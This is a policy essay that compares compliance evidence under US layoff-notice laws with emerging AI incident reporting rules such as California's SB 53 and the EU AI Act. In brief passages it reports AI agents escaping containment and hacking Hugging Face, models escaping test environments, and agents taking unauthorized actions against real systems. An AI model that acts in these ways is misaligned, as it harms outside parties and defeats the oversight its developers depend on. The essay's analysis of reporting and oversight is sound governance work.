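# What Mass-Layoff Notice Laws Show About Designing AI Incident Reporting Rules

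## What layoff notice laws and AI incident reporting laws require

A layoff notice law requires an employer to warn workers and public authorities before it closes a workplace or dismisses many people. An AI incident reporting law requires a company that builds or supplies AI systems to tell a public authority when one of those systems has caused serious harm or, under some laws, has behaved in a way that makes serious harm more likely. The national layoff notice law in the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, has been in effect since 1989. California's AI incident reporting law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027.

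Layoff notice laws and AI incident reporting laws cover different events but have the same structure. Each law describes an event that makes a report compulsory (the trigger), usually including a number or degree of severity (the threshold). The organisation where the event happens then decides whether it qualifies. More than three decades of layoffs have produced evidence of how organisations behave under such a rule, while AI reporting has produced very little so far. How much of the layoff evidence applies to AI reporting depends on how similar the two situations are, which depends on what the laws require.

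### The WARN Act

Legislators introduced the first federal bill on layoff notice in 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* (2013). A trade law the following year asked firms that planned to move operations abroad to give their workers 60 days' notice. A general duty to give notice was more contentious, and Congress enacted one, the WARN Act, only in 1988, without President Reagan's signature. It took effect in February 1989, and apart from small changes in terminology, its text has not changed since Congress passed it. In 2007 the House of Representatives voted to lengthen the notice period to 90 days and to make employers notify the Secretary of Labor as well, but the Senate never acted on the bill.

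The law is meant to give workers time to look for another job or start retraining while they still earn a wage. It is also meant to give state officials time to organise help and bring it to the workplace before the workers leave. After that, they become "more difficult to locate", according to *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a report by GAO, the federal audit office. The Act pays for no training, despite the word "retraining" in its title. It requires employers to inform people who can use the information, and leaves training and other help to other programmes.

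The U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* applies to employers with 100 or more workers, excluding part-timers, and to employers with 100 or more workers who together work at least 4,000 hours a week. It defines part-time workers unusually broadly, as those who average fewer than 20 hours a week or who have worked for the employer for fewer than six of the previous twelve months, even on full hours. These workers do not count toward the thresholds, but an employer that owes notice must give it to them too. The Act covers non-profit organisations but not ordinary government bodies. GAO reported that fewer than 2 percent of American employers had 100 or more full-time workers, but that those employers accounted for 64 percent of the labour force.

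A plant closing or a mass layoff triggers the duty. A plant closing is the shutdown of a single site (which can be an office), or of a distinct unit within it, in which at least 50 workers lose their jobs within 30 days. A mass layoff is a cut of at least 50 jobs at a site that stays open. A cut of fewer than 500 jobs counts only if it reaches a third of the site's workforce (the one-third rule). Job losses include layoffs of more than six months and cuts of more than half in a worker's hours that last six months, but not resignations, retirements or dismissals for misconduct.

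An employer that plans such an event must give written notice and then wait 60 days. The notice goes to the workers' union or, if there is none, to each affected worker. It also goes to the state unit that helps people who have lost their jobs, and to the chief elected official of the local government, typically a mayor. In this short document, the employer describes what it plans, states whether the change is permanent, gives the expected dates and names a contact. The employer does not have to notify any federal agency, though the 2007 bill would have required it to.

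No federal agency enforces the Act. The Department of Labor wrote the regulations, which appear in the eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), and explains them to anyone who asks. In the regulations, the department states that it has "no legal standing in any enforcement action", so it gives no opinions on specific cases. Workers, unions and local governments can sue in federal court for money, but a court cannot stop the closing or layoff. An employer unsure whether it owes notice therefore cannot get a binding answer in advance. Many employers ask anyway. GAO found that the state units in 36 states together received thousands of inquiries a year, including calls from employers asking whether the law applied to them. The department advises employers to give notice in every case.

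Several states have their own WARN laws, which may require longer notice, cover smaller employers or apply to smaller layoffs, according to the Congressional Research Service. California drops the one-third rule, so a layoff of 50 people counts whatever share of the workforce they make up, according to *WARN Act Attorney Defense Lawyer*, a comparison by the law firm California Business Lawyer. The federal Act only requires employers to announce their decision, whereas the European Union's Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 requires them to consult workers' representatives about planned mass dismissals and notify a public authority. In Great Britain, the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 imposes both steps on employers planning 20 or more redundancies at one establishment. The Canada Labour Code requires federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines,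 to notify the labour minister before dismissing 50 or more people at one establishment within four weeks, and the provinces have rules for most other employers.

### AI incident reporting laws

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for sorting job applicants and AI components in medical devices, to report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The term covers, roughly, grave harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition covers only harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused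 serious harm but did not.

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to procedures for tracking and reporting incidents, and can use those procedures as evidence that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

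The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them a year later. The Act as passed also set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. To the extent that those rules start late, Article 73 has little to apply to in the meantime. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite the analyst Anton Leicht's judgement that the Act's implementation has slipped repeatedly.

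California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a scale that only the largest AI projects reach. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within a set time after discovering it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Members of the public can report incidents the same way, under the statutory text on the legal database CounselStack. Every report must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. These summaries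 are due about every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the developers it covers, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents to the state. An earlier version of the law had its own definition of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues found that the final text adopts California's. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the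 other two laws, it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As of December 2026, only California's reporting requirement is in effect.

SB 53's reporting requirement may soon change. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The state considered the event to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on wider incident reporting, among other things (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The agencies' November report proposes expanding incident reporting. The accompanying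 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The legislature has not turned the recommendations into law.

Outside these places, developers of general-purpose models have few binding duties. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Many legislatures have yet to write their reporting rules, which is one reason to look at older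 reporting rules now.

### Incident reports and impact reports

The duties to report AI events described so far all call for incident reports, which cover a specific harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system. An impact report describes the effects of AI on people or jobs, whether or not anything went wrong. Suppose an insurer installs a system that handles claims exactly as its designers intended, and then dismisses 400 claims handlers. The insurer would not have to file an incident report under any of these laws, because there was no malfunction or accident. A government that wants to know how often people lose their jobs to AI systems in this way would need impact reports.

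Under this division, a WARN notice is a kind of impact report. Closing a factory is lawful, so an employer that announces it admits no wrongdoing. An incident report is much closer to an admission, since the company has to state in writing that its product hurt someone or got out of its control. Layoff evidence should therefore apply most directly to impact reporting, such as proposals that employers state whether AI caused a layoff. It applies to incident reporting by analogy. If employers hesitate to announce something lawful, AI companies have at least as much reason to hesitate to report something that may bring a lawsuit.

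The two kinds of report are also needed on different timescales. Qiao and colleagues argue that harms that spread quickly need prompt containment, while effects that build up over years, such as those on employment, need sustained monitoring and early adjustment. A six-month-old count of jobs lost to AI can still show a trend, but an incident report that arrives six months late is of little use for containment.

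### Why the comparison is reasonable

An employer knows which jobs it plans to cut, and when, long before anyone outside the firm does. Similarly, an AI developer has the logs, the test results and the engineers who can interpret them. Under SB 53, as Singer and colleagues describe it, the state trusts frontier companies because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and public bodies have the means to check what the companies tell them. To collect the facts itself, a government would need inspectors in a very large number of workplaces or a permanent presence in every AI laboratory.

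Under both kinds of law, the company that holds the facts also decides whether it has to report them. GAO stressed that employers are responsible for determining whether their layoffs meet the WARN criteria, and that workers must then work out for themselves whether the employer was right. Under SB 53, the form asks for the reasons an event qualifies, so a developer has to reach a legal conclusion before it can fill the form in. A developer that concludes the event doesn't qualify files nothing, and the regulator doesn't learn of that decision unless news of the event gets out another way, as it did with the Hugging Face hack.

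Disclosure also burdens the organization that makes it, while mostly benefiting others. Employers told GAO they feared that workers who received notice would leave early or commit sabotage. Of the 23 employers GAO interviewed that had given advance notice, 17 had seen some workers resign afterward, though only two called this a hardship, and two had experienced sabotage. The sample is small, and these employers chose to give notice, so they may have been the ones with the least to lose. Still, employers seem to have expected more harm than notice usually caused. An AI company that reports an incident can expect questions from regulators and customers, and perhaps a claim for damages. Nobody has yet measured whether AI companies also overestimate the harm from reporting.

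An organisation that must report an event will be tempted to read an unclear rule in its own favour if it has private knowledge of the event, the power to classify it and a reason to stay quiet. This applies to both layoffs and AI incidents, so the record of layoff notice laws is worth taking seriously when designing AI incident reporting rules.

### Four differences that limit it

*An employer decides on a layoff in advance, while a developer has to discover an incident.* The employer picks the date, so it knows that notice is due 60 days earlier, and it cannot plausibly claim to have been unaware of its own layoff. A developer may be unaware of an incident for weeks, and it has no duty to report during that time because California's deadline runs from discovery. Developers therefore have an incentive to monitor their systems less, since they will discover fewer incidents and have less to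 report. Layoff law creates hardly any such incentive. Even operators that want to find faults do not find them all through automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. The difference between layoffs and incidents is smaller under one WARN Act exception, which lets an employer shorten the notice when it could not reasonably have foreseen the circumstances behind the layoff. The employer is then reacting to events too, so lessons from those cases should apply to AI incident reporting better than most.

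*An AI developer has to estimate harm, whereas an employer can count workers.* Employers' counts are still disputed. GAO reviewed 68 reported court decisions on the WARN Act from 1998 to 2002 and found that disputes over the layoff thresholds came up more than any other issue. But a judge can eventually check the number against the payroll. An AI developer often faces a question of cause or degree. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), for example, harm that a model causes in combination with other software falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Two honest engineers could disagree about whether a model's contribution was material. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm when one model spreads it thinly across many people or deployments.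 Whether that harm counts as one incident or ten thousand may determine whether anyone has to report it.

*Laid-off workers know what happened to them, while people harmed by AI may not.* Enforcement of the WARN Act depends largely on the people who lost their jobs. A worker who arrives to a locked door knows the date and that no notice came. The worker may not know whether the layoff was large enough for the Act to apply, and lawyers told GAO that some employers manipulate the numbers so skilfully that employees struggle to tell. But the worker knows there is something to ask about. Someone rejected for a job by a biased screening system may see only a polite refusal. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and finding them then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Some harms will therefore go unnoticed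 by both the companies and the people harmed. California accepts reports from the public, which helps with events that people can see, such as an attack on their own computer systems, but does little for harms they can't see.

The same difference probably gives AI developers more reason than employers to stay silent. A developer that doesn't report an incident may hide it permanently, whereas an employer that withholds notice hides its plan for 60 days at most, because the layoff itself reveals it.

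*Layoffs are common, while the most serious AI incidents are rare.* GAO could compare actual layoffs with the notices employers filed because it had Bureau of Labor Statistics data on 8,350 plant closures and mass layoffs in 2001, and those data did not depend on the notices. No comparable data exist for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues, but it includes any alleged harm or near harm. Few of its entries would come close to meeting SB 53's reporting threshold, which even the Hugging Face hack did not meet.

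Small numbers limit what anyone can learn from the reports. Suppose ten incidents in a year meet the legal definition and companies report four of them. The compliance rate, meaning the share of covered events that were reported as required, is 40 percent. But with only ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 12 to 74 percent, which is compatible with both widespread evasion and fairly good compliance. With 2,000 cases and the same share, the interval would run from 38 to 42 percent. In a year without any reports, a regulator could not tell whether there had been no incidents or companies had failed to report them.

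Near misses are more common. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen unauthorized actions by AI agents against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. A law that collected reports of such events would give statisticians far more data, but it would also have to get companies to report events in which, as far as they could tell, nobody was hurt.

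## How often employers give the notice they owe

Nobody routinely records how often employers comply with the WARN Act. To estimate the rate, a researcher has to match a list of the layoffs and closings that required notice against a list of the notices employers filed. GAO has done this twice, for events in 1990 and in 2001, and both times found notices for fewer than half of the closings that appeared to require one.

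Economists have also tested whether the law made workers who lost their jobs more likely to receive notice after 1989. The first to do so, using survey data, found little or no effect. Thirty years later, other economists followed the same survey past 1991 and found a large increase.

### Matching layoffs with notices

The WARN Act required GAO to report on how the law was working, which it did in *Dislocated Workers* (1993). Morra (1993) presented the report to the Senate in testimony also titled *Dislocated Workers*, and described GAO's method. GAO started with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Mass Layoff Statistics programme, which finds large layoffs through claims for unemployment benefit and so doesn't depend on WARN notices. For 1990, the programme listed 194 closings and 1,412 layoffs in the 11 states GAO studied. GAO removed the events that did not seem to meet the Act's criteria,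 which left 149 closings and 235 layoffs. It searched the states' files for notices of the 149 closings and found none for 54 percent of them. It did not run the same search for the layoffs.

Employers that did file were often late. In a nationwide sample of 397 notices, 29 percent gave workers less than 60 days, and nearly half of those gave less than 30. The state units that help laid-off workers received 54 percent of the notices less than 60 days before the layoff or closing, and 20 of the notices after it had happened.

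The cost of preparing a notice probably does not explain why so many employers filed nothing. GAO surveyed the 397 employers that filed the sampled notices, and 61 percent of the 251 that replied put the cost below $500. Employers may worry more about productivity, which 29 percent said fell after they gave notice. But the survey, like GAO's later interviews, reached only employers that had chosen to file.

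GAO used much of the same method on a larger scale for its 2003 report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began with every closing and extended mass layoff it had recorded for 2001 and removed those that appeared exempt, which left 1,974. GAO asked all 50 states and the District of Columbia for their WARN notices and received records of 5,349. The Bureau compared the two lists by employer name and state and found notices for 717 of the 1,974 events, a compliance rate of 36 percent.

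| | Events in 1990 | Events in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Area studied | 11 states | All states |
| Closings that appeared to require notice | 149 | 1,026 |
| Share of those closings with a notice | 46% | 46% |
| Layoffs that appeared to require notice | 235 | 948 |
| Share of those layoffs with a notice | Not measured | 26% |
| Sampled notices giving less than 60 days | 29% | 32% |

The rate for closings is the same in both years. Compliance may still have risen or fallen somewhat between them, because the first study had only 149 closings, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 38 to 54 percent, and the 11 states were not a random sample. But there is no sign in the figures that another decade of experience with the law made employers more likely to follow it.

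The lower rate for layoffs fits what employers told GAO. They found it harder to tell whether the Act applied to a layoff than to a closing, because a layoff has to meet the one-third rule as well as the 50-worker threshold.

A notice can also comply only in part. About 90 percent of the notices in GAO's 2001 sample contained everything the regulations require, and 68 percent gave the full 60 days. If the same share of the notices that the Bureau matched gave 60 days, employers gave full notice of only about a quarter of the events that appeared to require it. Some of the shorter notices were lawful, because the Act has exceptions for circumstances such as natural disasters.

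### How far the 36 percent could be wrong

GAO wrote only that events "appear" subject to the Act. It could not call employers to check, because the Bureau had promised them confidentiality, and the unemployment data do not follow the WARN definitions exactly. The Bureau counted layoffs that lasted more than 30 days, but the Act covers only those longer than six months, and GAO does not list layoffs between those two lengths among its exclusions. The Bureau also identified events by counting benefit claims, some of which may have come from part-time workers or recent hires, whom the Act does not count toward its threshold. Some of the 1,974 events therefore probably required no notice. The problem with short layoffs does not affect permanent closings, so it may explain part of the difference between the two compliance rates.

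The matching may also have missed notices. A company can file a notice under its trading name and pay unemployment insurance under a subsidiary's name, so comparing names would not link the two. The Bureau had only the employer's name and the state, and Pennsylvania could not supply its records for July 2001. A reliable match takes a lot of work. *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024) linked about 20,000 notices from five states to government employment records. This involved searching online for missing addresses, scoring the similarity of company names with software that gives more weight to unusual words, and choosing the better of the top two candidates by hand.

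Other errors make compliance look better than it was. An employer that carried out two layoffs in one state and gave notice of one could appear to have given notice of both. When GAO asked the states for copies of 600 notices on their lists, they could not produce 40. They had lost or destroyed some, but in other cases the employer had never sent a notice and officials had learned of the layoff elsewhere, for example from a newspaper. GAO also used notices to the state as a stand-in for notices to workers, so it could not see whether an employer had notified only one of them.

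If, for example, 300 of the 1,974 events required no notice and the Bureau missed 200 notices, the compliance rate would be about 55 percent. For missed notices alone to bring the rate to 80 percent, the Bureau would have to have missed about 860, which is more than it found. It is therefore much more plausible that employers gave notice of about half of the events that required it than that they nearly always did.

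The labour economists Ronald Ehrenberg and George Jakubson nevertheless concluded in an early study that compliance was high, but that the Act reached few of the workers who lost their jobs. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), who cite the study in *Disclosing Plant Closings and Layoffs to Reduce Community Disruptions*, agree that the Act reached few of these workers but give no compliance rate to compare with GAO's. GAO's estimate deserves more weight, despite its flaws, because GAO compared individual events with individual notices.

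GAO counted some events as having no notice when employers had paid workers instead of giving notice, or had asked them to sign away their right to it. A missing notice therefore does not always mean that the employer ignored the law, though state officials had less warning in either case.

The 2001 data also contain 5,349 notices, well over twice the number of events that appeared to require one. GAO took this to mean that many employers give notice when they are unsure whether they must, as the law encourages them to. That is probably right for a good share of them, but there are other explanations. Three states sent notices that were not WARN notices, and six sent records dating back to July 2000. Some notices may belong to events that the Bureau failed to match, and others may concern layoffs that never happened. When Fallick, Foote and colleagues compared announced job cuts with each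 workplace's employment over the next six months, they found that employers had not carried out many of the cuts.

The same preliminary study divides employers that misjudge the rule into "over-compliers" and "non-compliers". A regulator that only counts notices cannot tell the two groups apart. With 5,349 notices for 1,974 events, it might well conclude that the law was working, even though employers had given no notice of most of the events that mattered.

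### Whether the law changed what employers did

Some employers would have given notice without a law, so a compliance rate does not show what the law achieved. To find its effect, researchers have to compare how often employers gave notice before and after the law began.

Addison and Blackburn (1994), in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act: Effects on Notice Provision*, used the Displaced Worker Survey, in which government interviewers ask people who have recently lost a job how it ended. They compared people who lost their jobs between 1983 and 1988, when notice was voluntary, with people who lost them between 1989 and 1991. They concluded that the Act had "at most a small impact" on notice of the required length, partly because its thresholds exclude many employers and layoffs. In a second article that year, Addison and Blackburn described the law as ineffective.

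GAO, using different data, concluded instead that employers were more likely to give 60 days' notice after the Act than before it. It compared its results for 1990 with its earlier survey, *Plant Closings* (1987), which had asked 2,600 business establishments about closings and layoffs in 1983 and 1984. But the earlier figure came from employers' answers and the later one from files of notices, so some of the difference could reflect the change of method.

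Addison and Blackburn based their conclusion on three years of data under the new law. *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024), by Bruce Fallick, Dylan Jacobs and Pawel Krolikowski of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, applied almost the same method to surveys up to 2022. Its sample contains about 45,000 people who had lost jobs because of a closing, a lack of work or the removal of their position. In 1990 and 1991, about 9 percent had received written notice at least 30 days ahead. The figure rose to about 20 percent in 1992 and 1993 and stayed at the higher level through 2022. The two studies' results are very similar for the years they both cover, so Addison and Blackburn read their data correctly, but the data ended just before the increase.

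The Cleveland Fed economists point out that notice increased in every region at about the same time, as one would expect if the WARN Act, a federal law, caused the increase. This makes a local cause unlikely, but it does not exclude other national causes, including changes in the survey itself. The early surveys covered jobs lost over the previous five years, while later ones covered only three. The economists reduced this problem by using only jobs lost in the two calendar years before each survey, but any remaining effect of a new questionnaire would also appear in every region at once.

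A more convincing test would compare workers at employers the Act covers with workers at employers too small to be covered. If the law caused the increase, it should appear mainly in the first group. Nobody has run this test with the survey, because it does not show which workers the Act covered. Still, the law probably caused most of the increase, since the increase is large and lasting, it concerns exactly the kind of notice the Act requires, and no one has put forward a better explanation.

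### Why the response may have taken years

The increase appears among people who lost their jobs roughly three to five years after the Act took effect. The Cleveland Fed economists say they have "no definitive answer" about why, but suggest that many employers at first did not know or understand the law, and that many doubted anyone would enforce it.

For the first suggestion, they cite GAO's finding that a third of the employers it surveyed in the early years were unaware of or unclear about the Act's provisions. The true share was probably higher, because the employer survey that Morra described went only to employers that had filed a notice. But GAO measured this once, before the increase. To show that ignorance caused the delay, one would also need evidence that it had faded by 1992 or 1993. GAO found that in 2003 state officials were still answering basic questions from employers and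 the Department of Labor had only just replaced its 1989 brochure, which suggests that confusion about the details, at least, had not faded. Employers may well have learned that the law existed while remaining unsure what it required.

The evidence on enforcement fits the timing better, since workers brought few lawsuits at first and more from 1991 on. An employer's lawyer would take the Act more seriously after seeing another company lose. But the evidence is only one increase in lawsuits followed by one increase in notice. The order could be a coincidence, or both could have increased as workers and their lawyers learned about the law.

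GAO found that compliance for closings was 46 percent in both 1990 and 2001. It should have been much lower in 1990 if employers ignored the law until 1992 and then began to follow it. The survey and GAO's figures could both be right if most of the improvement came in layoffs, which GAO did not match for 1990, or if employers began by notifying the state and only later put notices to workers in writing. Neither explanation has direct evidence. The survey gives good reason to think that employers gave more notice after a delay, but the reasons for the delay are still a guess, and the estimate of its length comes from that survey alone.

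### Whether wider state laws produced more notice

State WARN laws, several of which go further than the federal Act, also let researchers study how employers respond to a new duty. Because states passed these laws in different years, researchers can compare states with and without a new law at the same time, which they can't do with a federal law.

The Cleveland Fed economists plotted the share of workers with at least 30 days' written notice in three large states that had passed notice laws and three that had not. They saw no convincing increase around the date of any state law, and were not surprised, because the laws widened coverage only modestly. Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, used the same survey and found that state laws did increase notice. Among 17,086 workers who lost their jobs between 1993 and 2019, the share with lengthy written notice rose by about 4 percentage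 points more in seven states after their laws took effect than in states without such laws.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If the survey reaches 150 people in a state who recently lost a job, and 20 percent of them had notice, the margin of error is more than 6 points in either direction, so a 4-point increase wouldn't show up on a graph of that state. The Cleveland Fed economists note that their confidence intervals for single states are wide. Malik and Rabier could detect a smaller change because they combined seven states and adjusted for workers' age, pay, occupation and other characteristics.

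Malik and Rabier's estimate also has weaknesses. Most of their analysis leaves out workers in states that kept the one-third rule, unless those workers lost their jobs in a closing. This concentrates the sample on people the laws were likely to reach. But if the exclusion applies only to the years after a law took effect, as their definition of the affected group suggests, closings make up a larger share of the later sample. Employers give notice of closings more often than of layoffs, so notice would appear to rise even if no employer changed its behaviour. When Malik and Rabier excluded closings, they found increases of 2.9 points in states that had dropped the one-third rule and 0.7 points in states that had kept it. Neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. Their year-by-year estimates, which they describe as noisy, also peak at 2 points or less.

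Seven states are too few to show which part of a law matters. Notice rose by 6.8 points where the law covered employers with fewer than 75 workers and by 3.4 points elsewhere, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Surprisingly, notice rose by about 8 points in the three states whose laws, by Malik and Rabier's classification, gave workers no right to sue, and by much less in the other four. Malik and Rabier suspect that other features of the laws are responsible, since two of those three states, Iowa and Vermont, also cover small employers and have no one-third rule. A legislature could not tell from this evidence whether to lower the threshold or change how the law is enforced.

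### The weak-instrument problem

Malik and Rabier also asked whether notice helps people find work. Among workers in their sample, those with lengthy notice were about 5 percentage points less likely to spend time without a job, after adjustment for their other characteristics. But employers decide who gets notice. In the states with new laws, the workers who received it had been with their employer longer than average and had earned more, so they might have found jobs sooner even without notice.

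To get around this, Malik and Rabier used the state laws as an instrument, meaning something that changes who receives notice but has no other effect on whether they find work. They divided the difference in joblessness associated with a state law by the difference in notice associated with that law. The difference in notice is only about 0.04, so dividing by it multiplies the difference in joblessness by about 25. If joblessness happened to be 3 points lower in the states with new laws, for reasons unrelated to notice, the estimated effect of notice would be a reduction of about 75 points.

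Something like this seems to have happened. The standard calculation gave reductions in joblessness of 72 to 79 points, which Malik and Rabier call implausibly large. Their F-statistics, which measure the strength of an instrument, ranged from 1.5 to 7.4, and statisticians commonly treat a value below 10 as a warning. With a test designed for weak instruments, they could still reject the idea that notice had no effect on joblessness lasting more than a week, but that test does little to establish the size of the effect.

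Malik and Rabier therefore used another method, the local average response function, which gives more weight to workers whose notice seems to have depended on the law and less to workers who would have been treated the same without it. They estimated reductions of 5.3 points for any spell without a job and 6.0 points for spells of more than a week. In their summary, they put the effect at 4 to 7 points. They found no clear effect on later earnings or on the number of weeks without work.

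These estimates are believable in size, but they are almost the same as the 5-point difference in the simple comparison, which Malik and Rabier had warned against reading as cause and effect. Employers' choice of whom to notify may never have distorted that comparison much, or the new weights may not have removed the distortion, since they rely on the same small change in notice in the same seven states. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. A modest benefit from notice is plausible, but the finding that state laws increase notice is better supported than any estimate of what the notice achieves.

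### Judging an AI reporting law by its first two years

California's SB 53 will have been in force for two years in January 2028, and the New York and Illinois laws a year later. Legislators will want to know by then whether the laws work. The WARN Act looked like a failure in the worker survey after two years, and it still did after three. If incident reporting followed the same course, the improvement would not show in California until about 2029.

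How much of a similar delay to expect in AI incident reporting depends on the cause. Ignorance of the law should matter little in California, where SB 53's reporting duty falls on a small number of frontier developers with large legal departments. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is closer to the WARN Act because it will fall on many kinds of firms, including some, such as makers of medical devices, that may not think of themselves as AI companies. A slow start to reporting under the EU rule would therefore be normal.

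Doubt about enforcement could affect any of these laws. Until a regulator penalises someone for failing to report an incident, or publicly decides not to, developers can only guess how strictly it will read the definition of an incident. If that doubt caused the delay in layoff notices, the first enforcement cases will do more than time to improve incident reporting, and a regulator that brings none for several years should not expect reporting to improve.

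Changes to a familiar duty may take effect much faster than a new duty does. When New York lengthened its notice period in 2009, the typical notice there became longer immediately, according to the Cleveland Fed economists. Employers that filed notices already knew the procedure and only had to change a date. New York's AI law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers that already report in California will have little to learn. Weak reporting in the first year would therefore be harder to excuse in New York than in California.

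Low report counts in the early years are therefore a poor reason to repeal a reporting law, but they do not show that it will succeed later. More reports in the third year would not prove that compliance had improved. The growth of the AI Incident Database suggests that reports could multiply just because there are more incidents.

An early evaluation can still be useful if it checks individual events. GAO's match of closings to notices for 1990, the Act's first full calendar year, found the same compliance rate as its match for 2001, while the worker survey for 1990 and 1991 showed no sign of the later increase. GAO's two figures may agree partly by luck. Even so, a regulator would learn more about compliance by checking how many of the serious AI incidents known from other sources in 2026 and 2027 had been reported by developers than by counting all reports.

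## Which events must be reported

If a notice law covers few layoffs, most can go unannounced even when every employer complies. GAO estimated that the WARN Act required notice for only 1,974 (24 percent) of the 8,350 large layoffs and closings in 2001. The Act's definitions excluded the other 6,376, about five times as many as the 1,257 events for which employers seem to have owed notice and filed none. Some of the excluded events, such as the end of a harvest, are predictable, but half of the excluded events were layoffs that affected too small a share of a workplace's staff to count.

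AI incident reporting laws also depend on a definition, and the Hugging Face hack has already put California's to the test.

### The chain of tests in the WARN Act

An employer must give notice only if the event meets every test described earlier: 100 workers, 50 job losses at a single site, the one-third rule for layoffs, and a duration of more than six months. Some events that meet these tests are still exempt, such as those covered by the exemptions for seasonal work or finished projects.

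The 100-worker test is based on the company's whole workforce, but the 50-worker test is based on job losses at each site. A retailer that cuts 400 jobs by laying off 40 people at each of ten shops in different towns therefore normally does not have to give notice.

GAO had the Bureau of Labor Statistics subtract the events that failed a test from its list for 2001.

| | Layoffs | Closings |
|---|---|---|
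| All large events in 2001 | 7,097 | 1,253 |
| Size of workforce unknown | −1,070 | −50 |
| Fewer than 100 workers | −206 | −159 |
| Not a private employer | −125 | −1 |
| Below the one-third rule | −3,210 | Does not apply |
| Seasonal work | −1,254 | −10 |
| Contract completed | −165 | −6 |
| Strikes, leave, weather and disasters | −119 | −1 |
| Appeared to require notice | 948 (13%) | 1,026 (82%) |

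The 50-worker threshold does not appear in the table because the Bureau records only events with at least 50 claims for unemployment benefits, so the 24 percent is a share of large events only. The table also omits the six-month test, so some of the 948 layoffs may have been too short to require notice. But the Bureau set aside 1,120 events because it did not know the size of the workforce, and some of those probably did require notice.

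Coverage is higher when measured by the number of workers affected. The events that appeared to require notice involved about 661,000 of the 1.75 million workers who lost their jobs in large layoffs and closings that year, or 38 percent.

### What the one-third rule leaves out

The one-third rule excluded 45 percent of all layoffs, more than all the other tests combined. Those layoffs affected about 415,000 workers, an average of roughly 130 per layoff.

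Under this rule, whether an employer must give notice depends on the size of the workplace as well as the number of people who lose their jobs. An employer that lays off 50 of the 150 workers at a workshop must give notice, but one that lays off 300 of the 1,000 workers at a factory need not, because 300 is below both 33 percent of the workforce and 500 people. The smallest layoff that counts is 198 at a site with 600 workers, 330 at a site with 1,000, and 500 at any site with more than about 1,500. Yet 300 people looking for work in the same town need the same help whether their old plant employed 500 or 5,000, even if an employer might argue that a 10 percent cut is a routine adjustment for a large plant.

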